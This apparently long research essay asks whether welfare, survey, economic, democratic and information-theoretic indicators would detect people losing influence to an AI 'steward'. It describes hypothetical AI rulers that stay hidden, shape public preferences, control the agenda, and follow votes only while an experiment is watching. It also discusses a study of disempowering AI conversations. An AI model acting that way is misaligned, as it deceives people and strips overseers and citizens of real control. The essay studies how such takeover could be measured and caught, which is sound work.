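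Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than comparable countries. But oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Most published studies support some kind of resource curse, though several find it only after the oil price rises of the 1970s or only in certain regions. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil but that those already quite democratic did not, which fits Norway's experience.

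Readers of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One rejected the standard story of the resource curse. Another argued that an AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to kill everyone, so worrying about jobs made little sense. The second is a serious objection to a forecast, but it doesn't apply to the stewardship scenario, which assumes a benevolent AI.

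### A steward that doesn't need a reason

One reply to the sceptic is that dependence explains why *selfish* institutions treat people well. Parents look after their babies without depending on them for work or money. A steward that cares about people for their own sake could likewise provide hospitals for ever, even if it gained nothing from anyone's health.

That reply works only if the steward's aims stay good. Drago and Laine consider a company or country that takes over the world with good intentions, and they worry that people would have no recourse if the ruler turned out to be corrupt or a later transfer of power failed. An AI might be less prone to corruption than a person, but a faulty update or a saboteur could still change its aims.

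Suppose there is a chance $p$ each year that the steward's aims go wrong, and that nobody can put them right afterwards. The chance that they are still good after $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, this is about 55% after 60 years and 5% after 300.

Now suppose a democracy starts out well governed but is much less reliable, with a 10% chance each year of going from good government to bad. Its voters have a 25% chance each year of replacing a bad government with a good one. Over the long run, the share of years in which it has good government is

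$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.10} \approx 71\%.$$

During the first 33 years, the steward is more likely than the democracy to be governing well. From the 34th year onwards, the democracy is more likely to be governing well because it can recover, even though it goes wrong ten times as often.

These numbers are invented, and some others would make the steward look safer. If its yearly risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, its chance of still having good aims would never fall below about 86%. It might also keep several copies of itself to check one another, though the copies may share the same mistake. But a steward that nobody can correct has to be extremely reliable to keep welfare high for centuries, and a few good decades at the start would be weak evidence of that reliability.

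Even a steward with perfect aims might have rivals. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study described by Drago and Laine, argues that states must adopt whatever social structure lets them compete with other states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so they gave power to a small warrior elite. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men. If the country with the bridge had a neighbour whose AI spent everything on weapons and nothing on its people, the steward might have to close hospitals to keep up. A steward that ruled the whole world wouldn't face this pressure, but people would have nowhere else to go if it failed.

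### Would it know what was good for people?

Mill doubted that good intentions would be enough for a despot to govern well, because the job would also require an impossible amount of knowledge. The ruler would have to be "all-seeing", correctly informed about every branch of government in every district, with only the same 24 hours a day as a labourer. An AI largely avoids this problem, since it could inspect every hospital in the country each morning.

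Mill also argued that each person is "the only safe guardian" of their own rights and interests, even when those in power mean well, and this argument is harder to answer. His example was the British Parliament, which had no working-class members. He believed its members sincerely wanted to help workers and even made sacrifices for them, but that hardly any of them ever looked at a question as a worker would. On strikes, almost every leading politician was sure the employers were entirely right. Mill thought the workers' view was sometimes just as close to the truth, but that Parliament mostly ignored that view rather than rejecting it.

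A steward could avoid this mistake by asking every worker what they thought, but only if people had informed views to report. If Mill is right that people with no say stop forming such views, the steward's information would get worse with every generation. If the steward also shaped people's preferences, their answers would repeat what it had taught them. And unlike an election, a survey can't remove a ruler who has misunderstood what people need.

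Mill also expected a good despot to meddle more than a bad one. A bad despot may leave people alone once his own pleasures are taken care of, but a good one insists on showing them how to run their affairs better. His example is Colbert, the minister under whom French manufacturers had to use fixed production methods. An AI steward that imposed the best known method everywhere could similarly prevent anyone from finding a better one, unless it did the experimenting itself.

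He supports these claims by pointing out that free states such as Holland and Switzerland were more prosperous than the monarchies around them. These comparisons are weak evidence about an AI steward, because every despot in them was human and relied on human officials.

Ideas about what is good for people also change. Mill thought that some peoples still had to learn obedience before representative government would suit them. If someone had built a steward in 1861 and fixed its aims to match the most liberal opinion of the day, it might still be denying those peoples self-government while sincerely aiming to benefit them. People gave up such views partly because those who suffered under them fought back. A steward could instead revise its aims as opinions changed, but then it would have to distinguish moral progress from drift and from changes it had caused itself.

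### Choice in nursing homes

People might also become less healthy or happy simply because they no longer had choices to make. Welfare would then fall even if the steward's care never got worse. The most famous evidence comes from a nursing home in Connecticut, where residents received much the same care but some had more to decide.

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that old people in institutions declined partly because they had almost no decisions to make. For *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they chose two floors of a nursing home with similar residents, 47 on one and 44 on the other, and randomly picked which floor would get which treatment. On the first floor, the home's administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves, and each resident could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the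 second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. Nurses handed out plants and watered them, and the staff chose the film night.

Three weeks later, 93% of the residents with more responsibility were rated as improved, compared with 21% of the others. At an 18-month follow-up, nurses still rated the first group as healthier, and 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group.

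The gap in deaths is weaker evidence than it looks. If we treat every resident as a separate case, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Langer and Rodin published a correction in 1978 because they had overstated the gap's statistical significance. But the residents weren't separate cases, since everyone on a floor had the same treatment. With only one floor in each group, a kinder nurse or a flu outbreak could have produced the same result. The evidence on happiness is even weaker. The World Database of Happiness entry *Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that only 45 residents answered the question about how happy they were, and that 51% did not respond.

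In a study published the same year, the psychologist Richard Schulz randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups. Students visited three of the groups for two months. Residents in the first group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Those in the second could choose neither but knew the times in advance, and those in the third had visits at unpredictable times. The fourth group had no visits. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those with unpredictable ones, but no better than those who knew when to expect them. The benefit may therefore have come from predictability, which a steward could provide without giving anyone influence.

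The benefit didn't last after the visits ended. In *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions* (1978), Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years later. The groups with control or advance notice, which had gained most, had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. Each group had only about ten people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that losing control could be worse than never having had it. If so, the first generation under a steward might suffer more than their grandchildren, and average welfare could recover as the people who remembered having influence died.

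The choices in these experiments were about plants and visitors, so the results are most relevant to a welfare-directed steward that interferes in daily life. Neither study shows whether anyone's health would suffer from having no say in whether humanity settled other planets.

Evidence on whether people do well without jobs is also mixed. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* finds that losing work involuntarily tends to make people less happy, and that lottery winners often choose to keep working. But many retired people do well, and other activities can often provide the same benefits as a job. This suggests that people can adapt to not being needed, at least when they have chosen it or have something else to do.

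### Would falling welfare warn anyone in time?

Welfare seems unlikely to stay high for centuries if people lose their influence to ordinary states and companies. Those institutions would have lost most of their reasons to look after anyone, and the generous ones would lose ground to competitors. A steward with stable good aims might keep welfare high, but every past ruler has needed some people, so we can't judge from history how likely that is. A few good decades seem much easier to achieve. The Emirates had three under a human government that still needed workers.

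Even a temporary gap between influence and welfare would be a problem for anyone who used welfare as a disempowerment measure. Let $R$ be the last year in which people could still take back control, $F$ the year in which their welfare starts to fall, and $d$ the number of years it takes to publish the figures. A fall in welfare is a useful warning only if

$$F + d < R.$$

Suppose AI takes over the police in year 10 and people can no longer resist, but welfare keeps rising until year 30. If welfare data take two years to publish, the warning arrives in year 32, which is 22 years too late. A two-year delay is realistic, since UNDP's 2025 table contains data for 2023.

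The sceptic's own theory makes this order of events likely. If welfare falls because rulers no longer need people's work, taxes or consent, people can no longer protect themselves by striking, withholding taxes or rebelling. Life expectancy might well drop in the end, as the sceptic says, but by then nobody could do much about it. If the steward's aims stay good, welfare doesn't fall, so there is no warning.

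Wages could even rise for a while as people lose influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI takes over the remaining human tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because the people still working become more productive, and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone using wages to measure influence would see reassuring figures for most of the period in which people could still act.

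Kuwait may provide a small test of the delay between people losing influence and their welfare falling. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem counted it among ten countries that had newly begun moving towards autocracy in 2025. UNDP gave it a Human Development Index score of 0.852 for 2023, with a life expectancy of 80.4 years. If Kuwaitis live just as long in 2035 and still have less say in government, their loss of influence will not have shown up in a decade of welfare figures.

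Measures of political influence can also lag behind events. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) explains that nearly all its indicators of clean elections change only in election years, so any damage to American elections in 2025 could not yet have affected that part of the score. The overall US score still fell by 0.18 in a single year because V-Dem also tracks things that can change between elections, such as freedom of expression.

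Welfare could sometimes fall early enough for people to act on it. If AI put millions of people out of work while they still had the vote, they could respond to their lost income by electing a government that would address it. A benevolent steward would probably replace their wages before they felt the loss. That would be kind, but it would also remove one of the few signs in the welfare figures that might have alerted them in time.

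## How would social and economic indicators score a steward?

Suppose each of the five stewards takes over an identical copy of Norway. Each does nearly all the paid work in its country, and all five run the hospitals equally well. People can still speak freely, elections continue, and everyone knows about the steward unless it is described as hidden. The countries differ only in how the steward treats people's wishes and whether people can dismiss it. A statistician has to work out from the countries' published figures alone where people have lost influence.

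For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of popular content that AI creates and the depth of people's relationships with AI. Their political measures include the role of AI in lawmaking, courts and security forces, how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and the complexity of laws, since people cannot control laws they don't understand. A steward could score well on legal complexity by rewriting the tax code in ten clear pages, even if parliament could not change it.

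These suggestions don't include formulas. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, find that this kind of loss still lacks widely accepted metrics. The statistician would probably start with existing figures.

### Development and satisfaction

UNDP calculates its Human Development Index from three scores between 0 and 1. The health score $H$ is 0 for a life expectancy of 20 years and 1 for 85. The education score $E$ averages two fractions: the years of schooling a child can expect, divided by 18, and the years that adults have had, divided by 15. The income score $Y$ runs from $100 to $75,000 a head on a logarithmic scale. The index is

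$$\text{HDI} = (H \times E \times Y)^{1/3},$$

and anything above the top of a scale still counts as 1. Norway is already above the top of the income scale. If a steward raised life expectancy to 85 and gave everyone the full amount of schooling, the index would be exactly 1, whichever of the five stewards it was.

The index could also fall for reasons unrelated to influence. Suppose people spent fewer years in school because no job required more, and both schooling figures settled at nine years. The education score would be 0.55 and the index 0.82, well below Norway's current 0.970. This could happen as easily under a revocable steward as under one that ignored every vote.

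Gallup measures life satisfaction by asking people to place themselves on a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best life they could have. The average would probably rise in all five countries. It might rise least under the welfare-directed steward, which sometimes refuses people what they want, and most under the preference-shaping steward, which can give people more and make them content with what they get. A ranking by satisfaction could therefore put the steward that interferes most with people's minds above the one they can dismiss.

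### Asking people whether they feel in control

Some surveys include direct questions about control. In the World Values Survey, respondents rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out. In the European Social Survey, respondents are asked how much the political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does.

The two questions would give different results under the limit-setting steward. People there choose their own work, homes and town councils, so they could truthfully report having much control over their lives. Only their answers about government might reflect their lack of say over the country's long-term course, and only if they considered that course when answering. Both averages would probably fall under an open welfare-directed steward, because people would notice when it overruled them. Both could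 stay high under the preference-following steward, because the government does what people ask, and under the preference-shaping steward, because people rarely ask for anything other than what the government does.

If the steward is hidden, like Tegmark's protector god, the surveys cannot detect the loss of human influence. The average answer to the first question could stay at 7.5 while people's influence over the budget dropped to zero. A larger sample would not help, because everyone in the country could answer honestly and still be wrong.

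In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux expects people to miss even a loss that nobody conceals, because handing over decisions can feel like a convenience or a relief. In *Memetic Capture* (2026), Sahoo thinks the danger is greatest in culture. Sahoo argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but that the values they would use to notice something wrong with their culture come from the culture itself. That seems right about the preference-shaping steward but too hopeful about votes, since the people in the country with the bridge haven't noticed that theirs stopped counting.

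### How users rated disempowering conversations

A company that runs an AI system can also check whether users approve of what the system does. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude is the best evidence so far on what approval can and cannot detect.

The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm. An AI that confirms a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them creates a risk of *reality distortion*. A user who lets the AI decide whether a partner is a bad person risks *value judgment distortion*. Some users risked *action distortion* by having Claude write their romantic messages word for word and asking when to send them.

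Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have already been harmed by adopting a false belief, and in 0.018%, by acting against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the AI.

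The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Potentially disempowering conversations got higher approval for all three kinds of harm, but when the harm seemed to have happened, approval depended on the kind. Users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs up than average, while those who had adopted a judgment or taken an action that wasn't really theirs gave far fewer. Part of that drop comes from the method, because the researchers treated regret as one sign that harm had happened. Even so, the results suggest that approval falls when people recognise that something has gone wrong, rather than whenever something does.

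Approval ratings for the stewards should follow the same pattern. The welfare-directed steward that refuses cigarettes to a town of smokers would get low ratings from some angry residents. A preference-shaping steward would get very high ratings, and so might any hidden steward if people credited their own government with the results.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores an AI's replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then picked the replies the model scored highest. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, so this more refined form of approval did little to filter them out.

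The study is about individuals because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations. By their definition, a prisoner can count as empowered, and so can voters whose ballots change nothing. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see clearly or act on their values. The researchers give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, which doesn't count. Conversely, half the citizens under a revocable steward might score as disempowered because they ask an AI to write their love letters, yet still vote the steward out. Adding up millions of individual scores would not produce a score for the country, because none of them records what happened to the votes.

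### Who does the work and who makes the films

Labour's share of national income is workers' wages and benefits divided by the income of the whole country. Suppose a country earns 100 units a year before the steward arrives, and 60 go to workers. The steward raises the total to 400, but people now do so little paid work that their wages and benefits come to only 8 units. Labour's share has dropped from 60% to 2%.

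Labour's share would drop in the same way in all five countries, including the one with the revocable steward. People there might have voted to hand over their jobs, divided the other 392 units equally among themselves, and kept the power to reverse the arrangement next year. A statistician who used labour's share to measure disempowerment would report a near-total loss of human influence there, even though people were still in control.

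Labour's share of national income is somewhat useful because it shows whether an economy still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is one of the main reasons institutions listen to people, and workers who earn 2% of national income can achieve little by striking. A collapse in labour's share under a revocable steward would therefore be a good reason to check whether people could still enforce their right to dismiss the steward, but it would not show that they had already lost their influence.

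A steward could also bring labour's share back to 60% by paying people 240 of the 400 units to sit on committees and write reports that it never reads. The salaries of councillors who debate a bridge count as labour income whether or not anyone acts on their decisions.

Measures of how much people use AI have the same weakness. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people whose AI writes all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and many will be glad of the help. The post suggests combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with those users.

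Sahoo has turned several of the cultural suggestions into a formula, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- the share of people's attention that goes to things humans made;
- the share of decisions about what to publish or recommend that humans meaningfully oversee;
- the share of their social time that people spend with other people instead of with AI;
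- the diversity of what AI produces, compared with what humans produce.

The diversity score uses Shannon entropy, which is higher when culture is spread more evenly over more varieties. If humans produce eight equally common styles (3 bits) and AI produces two (1 bit), the score is 1/3.

Citizens' assemblies would set the weights, but this example uses equal ones. Suppose people under the revocable steward love AI-made films and talk to AI a great deal. Their four scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so the index is 0.45. A hidden preference-shaping steward might work through human novelists and editors, quietly helping those whose ideas it favors. Its country could score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, for an index of 0.925. These numbers are invented, but the formula allows them, and they wrongly give the hidden steward's country the higher index.

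Sahoo recognises part of this problem, which is that a community might freely choose AI culture and so lower its own score. Sahoo thinks such a choice deserves respect, though the tension has no clean solution. Sahoo also notes that the diversity score is only as good as the human baseline. If the steward shaped people's tastes until humans and AI both produced the same two styles, the score would be a perfect 1.

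### Opinion and policy

Political scientists have studied for decades whether governments do what people want. Some measure *agreement*, the share of issues on which policy matches majority opinion. Agreement is a form of success, so it is high whenever a steward happens to want what people want. Others measure *responsiveness*, which is how much more likely a policy becomes as support for it grows. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, writes it as

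$$\text{Policy} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Preferences} + e.$$

Here $\beta$ is responsiveness, $\alpha$ shows whether the government tends to do more or less than people want, and $e$ covers everything else.

The most famous study of this kind is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It uses survey questions about 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and records whether each change happened within four years. On its own, support among people on middle incomes predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added support among people richer than 90% of the population and the positions of interest groups, the coefficient for middle-income support fell to 0.03, while the coefficient for affluent support was 0.76. They concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but only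 because the affluent or organised groups want it too.

Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) argues that people in the middle do quite well out of "coincidental representation", in which they get the policies they want because the affluent want them too. The policies the middle likes best are usually also the ones the affluent like best. So even when the two groups support a policy to different degrees, policy turns out about as it would if politicians served the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens's *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* replies that the two groups' preferences don't coincide often enough for this to satisfy the middle class.

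Enns later questioned whether the data show unequal influence at all. Support for policies among middle-income and affluent people has a correlation of 0.94, so it's hard to tell which group politicians are following. In earlier work, Gilens addressed this by looking only at policies on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. An example with four invented policies shows how this can happen.

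| | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy the affluent like more | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Policy the affluent like more | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Policy the poor like more | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Policy the poor like more | 60% | 80% | 30% |

In each pair, 30 more points of support raise the chance of adoption by 15 points, so responsiveness is 0.5 for both income groups. But a straight line through all four policies has a slope of 0.65 for the affluent and only 0.04 for the poor. The poor seem to have almost no influence because the policies they like more are less likely to pass in general.

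One could reply that those policies are less likely to pass because the affluent don't like them. The invented numbers fit that explanation too. Enns accepts that the real data cannot show whether income groups have equal or unequal influence, and claims only that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups. *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), part of an exchange with Enns, adds that readers may always have understood the claim that rich people rule as relative. Its example is a recent election for mayor of New York, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite the support of very wealthy people. Even a single case like this is informative, because the two sides wanted different things and only one could win.

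A steward creates the same difficulty in a purer form. Suppose that policy depends entirely on the steward's own judgement, which has a correlation of $r$ with public opinion, and that we measure policy, judgement and opinion on scales with the same spread. If we leave the steward out of the equation, responsiveness to the public comes out as

$$\beta = r.$$

A welfare-directed steward that agreed with people as closely as affluent Americans agree with the middle would score 0.94 for responsiveness, even if public opinion had no effect on it. In principle, adding the steward's judgement to the equation would reveal this. But estimating the public's separate effect as precisely as if public opinion and the steward's judgement were unrelated would take about 8.6 times as many policies, since the number needed grows with $1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. Researchers would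 also need to know which policies the steward favoured before it acted, which is impossible if nobody knows that it exists. Enns makes a similar complaint about the American data, which count families with two schoolteachers' salaries as "affluent" and don't record what billionaires wanted.

The other stewards would score just as well. The preference-following steward would have high agreement and high responsiveness, and its policies would depend on what people wanted. The preference-shaping steward would have the same scores, but its policies would shape what people wanted. If a limit-setting steward refused what people wanted on ten of the 1,779 questions and let them decide the rest, agreement would be 99.4%, even if only those ten mattered to the country's long-term future.

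Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of Americans favoured a policy change, it happened only about 43% of the time. A steward that usually agreed with the public could easily score higher than American democracy on how often policy matches public opinion, so people might appear to gain influence when they had lost it to the steward.

A better test would use votes that are unrelated to the merits of the policy. Suppose fifty towns each have two possible sites for a bridge, don't mind which is chosen, and agree to let a coin toss decide how the council votes. A steward that built on its own preferred site would go against about half of the votes. A steward that knew about the experiment, however, could follow the votes until it was over.

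### Elections that still take place

V-Dem's electoral democracy index relies mostly on experts, who answer detailed questions about each country. A statistical model combines their answers and allows for the fact that some experts are stricter than others. The index has five components, each between 0 and 1: whether officials are elected ($O$), the share of adults with the right to vote ($S$), how clean elections are ($C$), freedom of association ($A$) and freedom of expression ($X$). V-Dem averages a product and a weighted sum of them:

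$$\tfrac12\,(O\,S\,C\,A\,X) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{O}{8}+\tfrac{S}{8}+\tfrac{C}{4}+\tfrac{A}{4}+\tfrac{X}{4}\right).$$

In the product, a lively press cannot make up for sham elections, but it still adds something to the country's score through the weighted sum.

All five copies of Norway still elect their officials, let every adult vote, count the votes honestly and allow free speech. With 1 for the first two components and 0.95 for the other three, each country scores 0.91, about as high as real countries get. The components don't measure what happens after the winners take office. The index follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who required that the constitution give elected officials control over policy. All five constitutions could still do so.

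Suppose a sixth steward abolishes elections but leaves people freedom of speech and association and a nominal right to vote. The country scores 0 for elected officials and clean elections, and 0.30 overall. Its people have no less influence than those in the country with the bridge, whose votes never change anything. The index would still show a large difference between the two countries, because one steward was more open about people's lack of influence.

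This formula could also be wrong in the other direction. People with a revocable steward might replace their politicians with binding ballots on every issue, much as in Banks's Culture. With no elected officials and no elections, they would also score 0.30. V-Dem counts referendums, but in a separate index.

This is a criticism of using the index to score a steward, which V-Dem did not design it to do. Human rulers who want to ignore voters usually have to rig elections, censor the press or arrest opponents, and the index detects these actions well. A steward can ignore voters without doing any of them, because it doesn't need to win elections to stay in power.

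### Counting decisions and who can reverse them

The share of consequential decisions that people make or can reverse comes much closer to the definition of human influence, but somebody first has to decide what counts as consequential. Suppose a limit-setting steward leaves people 990 of 1,000 public decisions and keeps the ten that fix the country's long-term course. People control 99% if every decision counts equally, but only 9% (990 parts out of 10,990) if each of the ten counts a thousand times as much as an ordinary decision, and neither weighting is obviously wrong.

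Counting who *makes* decisions also has the same problem as labour's share. People under a revocable steward may have delegated nearly everything to it, so they would make very few decisions, while the councillors in the country with the bridge would make many. Counting the decisions people can *reverse* is more useful, but that number is hard to observe.

The rate at which people overrule a steward can misrepresent their influence. Boudreaux, in the RAND interview, suggests tracking this rate over time, and Sahoo would count human oversight as meaningful only if people used their power to override at some minimum rate. But people would hardly ever overrule a steward that gave excellent advice, even if they could revoke its authority. The steelworks director under Asimov's Machines departs from instructions every time without affecting output, so the override rate is 100% even though the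 director has no influence.

It would be more informative to see what happens when people ought to object. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending supervisors examples that they should reject and checking whether they rubber-stamp them. A comment on the post warns that this would miss other failures, such as when supervisors spot an error but their institution is slow to act on it, or does not act because of concerns about liability. The bridge councillors would probably pass the test because they would catch a bad plan and vote it down, even though the steward would then find a reason to build it anyway.

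Moon and Boudreaux propose studying *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a question if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. In a fifteen-member council that decides by majority, any eight members form a minimal coalition, so there are 6,435 of them. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. In their model, people's collective agency reaches its end point when a single minimal coalition decides everything.

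A steward with final power is such a coalition, with a single nonhuman member. This includes the preference-following steward, because it could refuse any request, and the limit-setting steward, because it could move its limits. Human majorities remain decisive only under the revocable steward. This measure separates the five cases better than the others considered here, but only if the researcher knows what the steward could do. A researcher working from the council's rule book would still count 6,435 human coalitions, and one working from the record of past decisions couldn't distinguish a revocable steward from one that had simply never refused a request.

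Coalitions can also be decisive over a poor set of options. RAND uses the term "agenda control" for cases where an AI has no vote but shapes the options people see, so that they never hear of those it leaves out. The council could be free to choose between the northern and southern sites because the steward had made sure that nobody proposed a tunnel. A steward that shapes preferences could even let someone propose the tunnel, after making sure that nobody would want it.

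Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a single number, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but they offer it as shorthand, not as something to calculate. They acknowledge that any such score depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter and doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Heidari and colleagues, proposes combining several dimensions of power to track how it shifts among the groups that build, use and are affected by AI. This concerns how power is distributed among people rather than how much say humanity has. If a steward obeyed nobody, its developers would be as powerless as everyone else, and an index of inequality among people could show an improvement.

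### Predicted readings

Nobody has observed a country with a steward, so the table's entries are reasoned predictions. As at the start of this section, they assume that the steward is open, the economy is prosperous but people do little paid work, and elections continue. If the welfare-directed steward were hidden, its low and mixed survey results would move close to those of the preference-following steward. The top row shows the influence people actually have, for comparison.

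| | Preference-following | Welfare-directed | Preference-shaping | Limit-setting | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual human influence** | Considerable, but insecure | Little | Little that doesn't start with the steward | Local only | Considerable, if people can use their right to dismiss it |
| Human Development Index | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Life satisfaction and approval | High | Mixed | Highest | High | High |
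| Felt control over one's life | High | Middling | High | High | High |
| Felt say in government | High | Low | High | Middling | High |
| Labour's share of income | Collapses | Collapses | Collapses | Collapses | Collapses |
| Sahoo's cultural index | Low if people choose AI culture | Depends on what the steward thinks is good for them | Whatever the steward prefers | Low if people choose AI culture | Low if people choose AI culture |
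| Agreement and responsiveness | High | High if the steward mostly shares people's views | High | High on nearly all issues | High |
| V-Dem's electoral democracy index | About 0.9 | About 0.9 | About 0.9 | About 0.9 | About 0.9 |
| Share of decisions people make in practice | High if it follows their votes | Low | High | 99% or 9%, depending on the weights | Low if they delegate most of them |
| Share of decisions people can reverse against the steward's will | None | None | None | None | All |
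| Decisive coalitions, given what the steward could do | Steward alone | Steward alone | Steward alone | Steward alone | Human majorities |

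## How would mathematical measures of power score a steward?

The statistician with five copies of Norway had only published figures. AI researchers have also written formulas for power that start from a complete model of the world, including what would follow from anything a person might do. With such a model, we could detect a steward's control by changing the council's vote, leaving everything before it the same, and checking whether the bridge moved. Nobody has such a model of a real country, but if a formula misses the loss of influence even with perfect information, better data will not fix it.

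### Counting the futures a person can choose between

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment puts a number on this kind of preparedness:

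$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

Here $A$ is the person's action or series of actions, and $S'$ is the state of the world afterwards, as far as the person can perceive it. The *mutual information* $I(A;S')$ is how much, on average, you would learn about $S'$ by finding out $A$. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If everything the person could do leads to the same state, the mutual information is zero.

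Mutual information also depends on how often the person takes each action, written $p(a)$, and the formula uses the frequencies that maximize it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why with a case in which 99 of 100 possible actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. If a person chose at random, they would take the one different action 1% of the time, and the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits. If they took it half the time, the mutual information would be 1 bit, which seems right for someone who can produce two different effects. Because it uses this maximum, empowerment measures what people could do rather than what they usually do, so the ability to dismiss a steward counts toward people's scores even if they have never used it.

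When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states a person can bring about. Suppose Ana, one of the three voters from the earlier example, can choose among four jobs. She also has the deciding vote on whether the country sends settlers to Mars, because the other two voters have split. She can bring about 4 × 2 = 8 different states. Then a steward takes over. It creates so much wealth that Ana can choose among 16 jobs, but it rules out settling Mars.

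| | Jobs open to Ana | Outcomes for Mars she can bring about | States she can bring about | Empowerment | Counting Mars alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the steward | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Under the steward | 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 bits | 0 bits |

Ana's empowerment rises by one bit although she has lost her only say in a collective decision. The formula works as Klyubin and colleagues designed it to, since Ana can bring about more futures than before. But it counts a choice of job and a choice about Mars on the same scale, so enough of one makes up for the loss of the other.

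Researchers can avoid this by choosing which outcomes to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future an agent wants to control. With a sensor for Mars alone, Ana's score falls from 1 bit to 0. But a broader sensor has the same weighting problem as a count of decisions. If a limit-setting steward left people a thousand yes-or-no votes on local questions and took away the one about Mars, their score on a sensor for all collective outcomes would fall from 1,001 bits to 1,000.

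Hiding the steward would change what Ana thought her score was, but not the score itself. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, the control an agent could really have, from *subjective* empowerment, the control it believes it has. The councillors who argued over the old mill had 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the bridge but no objective empowerment. Surveys of felt control measure, at best, subjective empowerment.

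### Why individual scores don't add up

Ana had a casting vote, which is rare. Suppose instead that each of the other two voters favours the better option with probability 0.9, as in the earlier example. The better option then wins 99% of the time if Ana votes for it and 81% of the time if she votes against it. Her vote can carry at most 0.08 bits into the result. The three voters together have full control of the result, which is one bit, but their separate scores add up to only 0.24 bits.

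In a country of ten million, each person's score for national decisions would be too small to notice. A steward could abolish every national vote and leave everyone's individual empowerment almost unchanged. As with decisiveness, a measure of *human* influence has to score the public as a group. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several who interact, so replacing "the person" with "the public" is not enough. Treating ten million people as one agent also assumes that they could all coordinate, which would give a divided country too high a score.

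### One person's helper, another's obstacle

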